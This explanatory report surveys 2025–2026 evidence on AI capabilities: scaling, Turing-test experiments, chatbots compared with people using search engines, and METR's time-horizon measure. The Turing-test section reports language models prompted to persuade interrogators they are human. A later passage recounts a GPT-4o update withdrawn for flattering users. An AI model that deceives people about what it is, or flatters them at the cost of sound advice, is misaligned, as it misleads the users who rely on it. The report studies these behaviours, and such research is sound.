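Current products keep a model's weights fixed during use, but neural networks do not require this. A company can train a model further on records of its use, and in effect does so when it releases a new version. Training continuously for each user is harder because new training can damage old skills, and the company would have to keep testing the model as it changed. Larger pretraining runs do not solve these problems by themselves.

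### New ideas or more scale

Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought models generalised far worse than people. Chollet (2025) likewise said in a conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

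The history of the first ARC test supports them. The test uses visual puzzles in which the player must work out a rule from a few examples. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3, which OpenAI built on the GPT-4o base model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation to answer. Part of the gain may have come from o3's training on the test's public examples. Even so, a new way of training and using the same base model raised the score far more than years of larger pretraining runs had.

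In an older case, however, a larger model was enough to beat chance on a test where experts had thought a new idea might be needed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed, and it scored above chance.

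Wei and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps improved results on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more, so a researcher who tried the idea on a much smaller model would have concluded that it didn't work. This record suggests that ideas and scale make each other more valuable, which makes it hard to say which of them caused a given advance.

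Sutskever and Chollet were right that pretraining alone would not have produced the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Their argument is much weaker against forecasts that include reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as most do. By September 2026, a language model trained in those ways had learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than the people whose performance set the standard. Chollet had designed his tests to measure this kind of generalisation. If continual learning is still missing, it may also arrive as a new training method that works best on a large base model. Scaling laws cannot predict when this would happen, because they describe the returns to existing methods.

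## Experiments on human-like conversation

Most experiments that compare a model's conversation with a person's use some form of the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game.

### The imitation game

Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. He then replaced the man with a machine and, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who are you?*, asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Turing's paper contains several variants of the game, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), so later researchers have had to choose many of the details themselves.

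In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. Interrogators sometimes doubt real people too, so a machine's score means little without the score people get in the same test. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and picks the one who seems human. A machine that interrogators cannot tell from a person is picked half the time. This test is usually harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare them directly.

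The usual five-minute limit comes from a separate prediction in Turing's paper. He thought that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. A machine could meet that prediction by fooling 30% of interrogators, but researchers now usually require 50% in a three-party test.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 against real people

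*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5 in 15-minute conversations. The participants were 205 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its 150 games, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 17%.

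ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention, since a machine could also score 50% if they were not. They could evidently recognise a weak opponent. GPT-5's score was only just significantly above 50%.

The same paper reports two earlier studies with a five-minute limit, one of 126 psychology undergraduates and one of 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human answering questions. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

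| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with a persona could pass for a layperson to other laypeople in a short text chat. Interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and GPT-4.5 scored 73% because it fitted that idea better than the human participants did, which doesn't mean it was more human. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. The human participants weren't told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been.

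Undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human more than two-thirds of the time.

The results don't show that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at human-like conversation. Among Prolific workers, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower, but it also faced three times as much questioning. Llama, the same model in both studies, scored 9 points lower in the longer one. The remaining 7-point difference is small enough to be chance. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer study, so the researchers could not test the two under the same conditions.

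Earlier generations did clearly improve at passing as human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an online two-party test in which GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of games, GPT-4 with its best prompt in 49.7%, and real people in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled two-party test in which interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67%. GPT-4o later reached 77% with a persona. After that, the test could show little further progress between generations.

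### Scale and instruction

A paragraph of instructions giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its score by 37 points. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, a newer and larger model, raised the score by only 15 points when both used the basic prompt. With that prompt, neither model did significantly better than ELIZA.

The basic prompt explained the game and the interface, and included recent news that the model could not have known from training. GPT-4.5 still failed to work out that it should sound like a casual young person with gaps in their knowledge, advice that a person in the same position would not need. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

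Scale is still relevant, because the same persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and Llama's by only 18. The persona plausibly helps because pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and the prompt selects one. Post-training could make that choice permanent. Companies generally train their chatbots to behave as helpful assistants and to admit to being AI, which makes them less likely to pass a Turing test. A low score with the basic prompt therefore partly reflects what the developer wanted.

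Forecasting whether larger models will learn to seem human without being told how requires comparing successive generations given the basic prompt. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-5 only the persona prompt, so their basic-prompt results stop at GPT-4.5.

### Recognisable style

Models' ordinary writing has become harder for people to recognise. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues showed more than 3,800 people a short story about a social situation, such as a lie or a misunderstanding. Each person then read two correct answers to a question about the story, one by a human and one by a model that had not been told to imitate people, and had to say which was which.

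The researchers measured sensitivity, which is zero for someone who only guesses. When people had to find the AI answer, their sensitivity was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to find the human answer, it was 1.10 and 0.27. At these sensitivities, a judge with no preference for the first or second answer would be right about 71–75% of the time with GPT-4 and 55–65% with GPT-5. This somewhat supports the claim that GPT-5 "feels more human", though the researchers tested single written answers, not conversation.

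People had been able to recognize GPT-4 by its long, repetitive answers. GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than people's, but they had more punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many participants still treated length as a clue. Frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers because they looked at the right features.

GPT-5's style was less recognisable than GPT-4's, but a statistical model that used 12 features of the text could still separate its answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. GPT-5 itself was also much better than people at telling the answers apart.

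Live conversations contain similar traces. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute Turing tests. The original interrogators had picked the human in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, picked the human in 89%, and the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so in 78% and 76%.

The persona misled the language models as well as people. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified machines without a persona 96% of the time, but those with one only 59% of the time. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, did about equally well on both. It was poor at recognising ELIZA, whose writing is unlike a modern model's, although both language models identified ELIZA every time. These automated judges were newer than the chatbots they examined and may have seen similar text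 in training, so they might do worse against current models. But the results show that a layperson's failure to notice a difference is weak evidence that no difference exists.

### Friends, experts, groups and voices

An interrogator who knows the person being imitated has more evidence to judge by than a stranger does. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with a system that impersonated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. The interrogators, who were the author's friends and colleagues, chatted for up to ten minutes about an imaginary problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

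The interrogators chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also impersonating the author, and interrogators found the system more convincing in seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The usual test would have shown that friends could tell the difference only if the real author had won at least 15 of the 20 rounds. The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, which would have been the easiest way to expose an impostor.

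Specialists have not always done better than laypeople. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read counselling transcripts and judged whether the therapist was a human or a language model. In this style of counselling, the therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. The experts were right 56% of the time, but they would have done better by answering "AI" every time, because language models had played the therapist in two-thirds of the transcripts. They also rarely agreed with each other beyond chance. This counselling follows a recognised method, which may make it easier to imitate than free conversation, and the experts could not ask questions.

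Experiments on group conversation have given mixed results. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that people comparing real online discussions with generated ones picked the human discussion 61% of the time, and that longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify. The paper suggests that Llama 3 may write less polished, more natural replies than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tuned for reliability. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put people and small, openly available models into live chat rooms of four for three minutes. The 17 human participants identified who was human with 72% accuracy. People's messages averaged 5.3 words, and the models' were more than three times as long. Larger models might have adapted better to the pace of a group chat.

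Machines did much worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded conversations between 28 people and nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly 400 judges listened to recordings that mostly lasted less than a minute. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese.

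The systems scored close to people for logical coherence and for remembering what someone had said earlier in the short exchange. Their main problem was how they sounded. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they left out the hesitations and breaths of ordinary speech. Better text prediction would not necessarily fix any of these faults. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the voice products of late 2026, but the scores do show how much a text-only test leaves out.

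### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much longer test is the subject of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil says that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor says that none will. Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*:

- Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours in all.
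- The judges must not know the human participants, even by reputation. All the participants, human or machine, may invent their life stories.
- The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four participants from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A two-hour interview would be eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games and, at the same pace, would run to about 176 messages instead of 22. The judge would have far more chances to return to an earlier answer or notice a contradiction. Judges chosen for the task would probably also prepare better than paid volunteers. Few interrogators in the five-minute studies typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, but those who did were the most accurate.

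With only three judges, however, luck plays a large part. A computer with an even chance of convincing each judge would convince at least two of them half the time. The rules allow test sessions before the deadline if someone pays for them, so a computer could have several attempts.

No computer had won the bet for Kurzweil by October 2025. At that time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that one would, in answer to Matthew_Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The Turing tests published since then have been far shorter than the bet requires, so they cannot settle it.

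### The quality of the conversation

A model that passes for human in a Turing test is not necessarily good to talk to. In the five-minute studies, not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a partner was human. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A model could do well by hiding knowledge that a user asking about a tax form or a poem would want it to use.

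*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, is one attempt to measure the quality of answers directly. The 47 volunteers, mostly professionals who used chatbots daily, put the same 62 questions to ten AI products. They then compared each answer with one written by experts, without knowing which product it came from, and rated it from 1 (completely unfaithful to the experts' answer) to 5 (completely faithful). The researchers converted these ratings to a deviation from 0% to 100%, so that a rating of 3 became 50%.

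Eight of the ten products, including ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, had deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%, too close together to separate statistically. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 47.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash, at 49.4%. On the ten questions about conversation, Gemini did best with a deviation of 37.5%, followed by Claude at 55.1%. ChatGPT's deviation on those questions was 79.1%.

Aledhari and colleagues list diminishing returns from scale as one possible explanation for the cluster of eight, along with similar training methods and the limits of their own test. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the study compares products at one time and doesn't relate their scores to training compute. The eight are also not fully independent, since Microsoft's Copilot was also running GPT-5.2. Two models did far better than the rest, and neither was its company's most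 powerful, so the cluster cannot be a limit on language models in general.

The measure is also narrow. An open question can have many good answers, but a reply that differs from the expert's loses points even if it is correct and well written. Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the difference between the two groups ranged from 0 to 73 points across questions whose expert answers had a similar style. But the study measures agreement with an expert, not how much someone enjoys a conversation. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, does not show the same gap between the two groups.

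There is less evidence that prose has improved between model generations than there is about style. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was less wordy than GPT-4, which most readers would welcome. But people who preferred o1 to GPT-4o did not prefer it on some language tasks, so training that rewards correct answers doesn't automatically make writing more interesting.

Some updates have made models more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was too agreeable, and said the company had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. That problem came from post-training, so a larger pretraining run would not by itself prevent it. People may also rate flattering replies highly, so a model can become a worse adviser while its scores improve. This one episode doesn't show whether flattery has increased or decreased from GPT-4 to GPT-6.

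Remembering conversations over weeks is a separate ability from keeping track of a single chat. The speech systems were nearly as consistent as people within a minute, and GPT-5 held up for 15 minutes, but neither experiment had the same pair talk again later. A large store of old messages may not be enough to make a model seem like a familiar person. Wellyanto and colleagues describe the Individual Turing Test, in which models wrote replies based on about ten years of a volunteer's private messages. The replies were much more convincing to strangers than to people who knew the volunteer.

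## The comparison with a person using a search engine

People often ask chatbots questions they could have looked up themselves. The claim that current models amount to a person with a search engine means that, on such questions, a model with web access answers about as well as an ordinary capable adult who has the same access and a reasonable amount of time.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* that the model almost always did better than he would have done by searching for the same amount of time. He thought this was mainly because it ran searches and assessed the results faster. He asked it, for example, whether Starbucks sold cake pops in Britain and when Heathrow had replaced its bouncy rubber walkways. He still used his laptop for searches with more at stake. Willison is an expert user who enjoys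 catching the model's mistakes, and he didn't time himself against it, so a fair test needs other people and a fixed set of questions.

### Everyday questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients a clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to a US government website. Another shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard that Wikipedia reported in 2020. Each question has one short correct answer.

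People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes on the simplest and 17 on the most complex. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly, even though the researchers chose the best plugins for each question by hand. The researchers also typed the questions into a search engine and read only the first page of results. This sometimes answered the easiest questions but not the harder ones, so people scored well because they followed up several sources and combined what they found.

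The 92% figure is probably too high for an ordinary person in a hurry. It comes from paid annotators who were checking draft questions, and the team fixed or dropped the questions on which the annotators disagreed.

Models have since caught up. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, scored 67.4% in 2025, according to *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 165 of the questions. Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 64.8% at about $4 per question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of that for 74 cents per question. In June 2026 a system from the company CustomGPT.ai correctly answered 281 of 301 questions with unpublished answers, or 93.4%, as the company announced in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). The system is software that can run models from different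 companies, so part of the credit belongs to the software. On everyday questions of this kind, the claim was clearly false in 2023 but true by mid-2026.

### Graduate science questions

Other questions are hard because the searcher can't understand what the search finds. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was meant to be a test that a search engine would not help with. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how specialists wrote the questions and skilled people from outside each field tried to answer them with unrestricted web access. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes.

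Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers, and 65% means the experts knew about 53%. Half an hour on the web gave capable non-experts very little of the knowledge that specialists get from their training.

GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, slightly more than the non-experts. Researchers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. The page also gives human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those come from the full set. Diamond includes only questions that both checking experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the same experts would have scored 100% on it and the non-experts less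 than 50%.

The selection makes a precise comparison with experts impossible, but it hardly affects the comparison with laypeople. A layperson with a search engine would do far worse than GPT-6 Astra on these questions, since even the skilled non-experts did far worse. The result does not extend to ordinary questions, because GPQA deliberately chose questions that are hard to answer by searching.

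### Facts that are hard to find

OpenAI's BrowseComp tests persistence in searching. Each of its 1,266 questions gives a series of clues to something obscure, and the answer is easy to check once found. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the question writers made sure that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes and that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research had also failed. The test was therefore biased from the start against both people and the models of the time.

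Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp in 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0%, or 93.3% when several copies worked together, according to a table from R&D World (2026). *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that human searchers solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, although they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

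These scores exaggerate how well models search, because a model may be able to answer without searching. Anthropic has also pointed out that some of BrowseComp's answers have leaked onto the public web. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without tools and gave each four attempts per question. The best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

Three newer tests reduce this advantage. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, such as software flaws and sports results. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 800 questions, written by AI agents in English and Chinese, whose answers depend on information from 2026. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has questions about Korean music, places, exams and other local subjects, and four native speakers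 were given 60 of them. The table compares people with the strongest model tested on each set, except that the BrowseComp row uses GPT-5.4 to allow comparison with the row below.

| Questions | Time people had | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | At least 2 hours before giving up | 30% | GPT-5.4: 72% |
| Facts from the previous 90 days | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% | GPT-5.4: 43% |
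| Facts from 2026, in English and Chinese | Up to 2 hours | 22% | Claude Opus 4.8: 46% |
| Korean subjects | Up to 30 minutes | 15% | GPT-5.5: 43% |

People found the recent facts no harder than BrowseComp's older ones, but GPT-5.4 scored 29 points lower on the recent facts. Much of its lead over people on BrowseComp had come from what it already knew. It still did better than people on the recent facts, as did seven of the other ten models tested. The remaining three did slightly worse.

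The Korean experiment most closely matches the original claim, because people and GPT-5.5 answered the same 60 questions. The people could use any search engine but no AI, and they got 9 right. GPT-5.5 could make only ten searches per question and got 26 right. It led 15 to 1 on the 30 questions written by humans and 11 to 8 on the 30 written by an AI, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. The AI-written questions were ones that two smaller models had failed, which biased that set against models.

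All these questions are unusually hard, and each set excludes some questions that people or models found easy. The scores support the fairly narrow conclusion that, by spring 2026, the best models were better than ordinary people at finding obscure facts, even when the models could not rely on memory, but still missed more than half of those facts.

Models sometimes fail late in a search, at steps a person would find easy. Lee and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the size of a PDF file in a research archive. It found the right part of the archive but gave the size of a neighbouring file. On a baseball question, it identified the right player and found his match records, but picked the wrong date because it hadn't compared all his games. A person who had got that far would probably have made a list and checked it.

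### What a model remembers and what it looks up

A search adds text to a model's prompt but does not change its weights. The model still needs background knowledge from its weights to choose a query, recognise a reliable source and understand a technical page.

Willison asked GPT-5 for the official legal name of the University of Cambridge. The visible summary of its reasoning showed that it already had the right name, but it searched to confirm it and replied after 19 seconds with a source. For a simple question like this, search adds little to the answer but lets the user check it.

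The benefit of tools depends heavily on the question. On Wang and colleagues' questions about recent facts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% without tools and 46.2% with them. The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, many of which require reasoning that no web page supplies. In R&D World's table, tools raised Claude Mythos 5's score on that exam from 59.0% to 64.5% and GPT-5.5's from 41.4% to 52.2%.

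This exam can't test the claim directly because it doesn't include a layperson with a search engine, but it does show how fast models have improved on expert questions. The best score in early 2025 was 8%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

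Singh and colleagues also gave their small models a searchable library, to study the trade-off between memory and search. For each question, software added the five most relevant passages to the prompt. The researchers varied the size of the model, the amount of training text and the size of the library. A fairly small library, with one token for each of the model's parameters, typically provided 91% of the largest improvement they saw from any library.

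Researchers also filled the library with text the model had already trained on, and this gave 72–92% of the benefit of a library of new text. A model evidently doesn't retain everything in its training text, and much of the value of looking something up comes from recovering what it only partly retained. People use reference books in a similar way.

Whether larger models need search less depends on the measure. Smaller models gained more from search in the probability they gave to the right answer, but larger and better-trained models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests, perhaps because they could use a passage to rule out the wrong options. These models were tiny and could not follow up one search with another, so the percentages may not apply to GPT-6. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that search engines make larger models unnecessary.

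*LiveBrowseComp* examined how agents combine search with what the model already knows. In more than half of their searches, the key term first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in earlier search results. The agents often guessed an answer and then searched for confirmation. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models examined used it less than a third of the time.

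The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool running. The share of questions that the models answered correctly at least once in four attempts fell from an average of 26.1% with no search to 6.2%. The paper treats this as a failure to search properly, which is partly unfair, since a careful person who found no support for a hunch might also drop it. The models' low use of good documents is harder to excuse, and it helps explain why scores fell so far on recent facts.

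### Forecasts from public information

Forecasting contests test what people and models can do with search when no page contains the answer. Everyone has access to the same public information, so their results depend on what they find and how they weigh it. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

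Metaculus also compares the best forecasting bots with professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Professional forecasters have a record of forecasting accurately, so they are a much higher standard than a layperson with a search engine. Bots that match them must be well ahead of most people on this kind of question. But the builders of these bots decide how the model searches and how to combine its estimates, so someone who just asks a chatbot for a probability may get a less accurate one.

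### People who rely on a chatbot

The comparisons so far have put the model in the place of a person using a search engine, but most users want to make better decisions themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until they all agreed on the right response to each. The five possible responses ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants read one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

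The researchers randomly assigned laypeople to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named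 one, about 47% of the control group would.

The transcripts show that the models performed below their ability because many users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations.

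Users were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The users' final lists were shorter, but only 38.7% of the conditions on them were relevant. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some of the fault lay with the models. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

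Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did but less often than the models that had read the whole scenario. Spreading the information over a conversation apparently causes some of the drop in accuracy, even when the user writes clearly.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, before reasoning models became common. Newer models may produce better questions and more consistent advice, but the trial can't show whether they do. The trial also used common conditions, for which people may already recognise the symptoms or know which website to visit. But it does show that a model can score highly on its own without benefiting its users. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which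 their users scored below 20% in the trial.

### Guesses and outdated answers

Most of these tests count a wrong answer and an admission of failure as equally bad, although a wrong answer can be much worse for someone who has to act on it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the four people left 44 of the 60 questions blank and got 9 of their 16 answers right. With one point added for each right answer and one deducted for each wrong one, they would have scored 2. GPT-5.5 got 26 questions right, and would have scored minus 8 if it gave wrong answers to the other 34. On the full set of 300 human-written questions, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 32 percentage points.

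Models differ greatly in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

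These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model lacks the answer to, not among all its answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each lacked the answer to 30 questions out of 100, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 18 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 12, while Gemini 4 Argon would give about one wrong answer. The test measures factual recall, so the rates could be quite different when a model can search. The low rates for both Gemini models show that language models don't have to guess often, but larger models won't necessarily guess less unless developers train them to.

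Chatbots that look things up can still give outdated answers. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the practical details of voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website.

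The test had no human comparison group, so it can't prove that a voter with a search engine would have done better. Many probably would have, because a local election office usually publishes the deadline and the polling station's address on one page, and a voter who finds that page can see who published it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison with a person using a search engine understates what current models can do when the hard part is understanding the material or weighing a lot of evidence. More time on the web would not have given GPQA's non-experts a chemist's understanding. The comparison also understates the models' speed. Willison's searches mostly took between a few seconds and three minutes, and he ran them from his phone while doing something else.

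The comparison overstates the abilities of language models when the answer is recent, local or easy to find on an official page, and a mistake would have serious consequences. A person using a search engine may be slow, but usually knows which page the answer came from and can tell when the search has failed. A model can also give its sources, but users have to open them to get the same protection against mistakes.

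The comparison is most misleading when used to predict how much a chatbot will help. A person using a search engine both knows the symptoms and acts on the result, but a chatbot user must also pass the relevant facts to the model and judge its reply. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study lost most of the models' advantage in those two steps, and a model with better knowledge would not necessarily reduce the loss.

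Some answers are also not on the web. Willison asked GPT-5 for a plan of some vaults cut into a cliff in Exeter. After several searches, it concluded that a plan probably existed in an archaeology report from 2000 that nobody had put online. It drafted an email to the archive but could not send it. Research often begins when searching has shown that someone must get the information another way.

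## Research tasks scored against skilled people

Research takes days or months, while looking up a fact takes minutes. To compare models with skilled people on longer tasks, testers need a single scale for tasks that otherwise have little in common. METR uses the time each task takes a person.

### Measuring a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30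 times faster.

The method has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the time themselves.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, it has to reach a human standard to succeed.
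3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's two horizons.

The curve is logistic, with this formula:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% horizon.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
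- σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the two logarithms cancel and the success rate p is 50%. The success rate is 80% when β(ln h − ln t) equals 1.39, so a flatter curve (a smaller β) puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one.

The people in this comparison are specialists who are new to the project. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. On that evidence, a horizon of 12 hours might correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knows the code.

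### From seconds to hours

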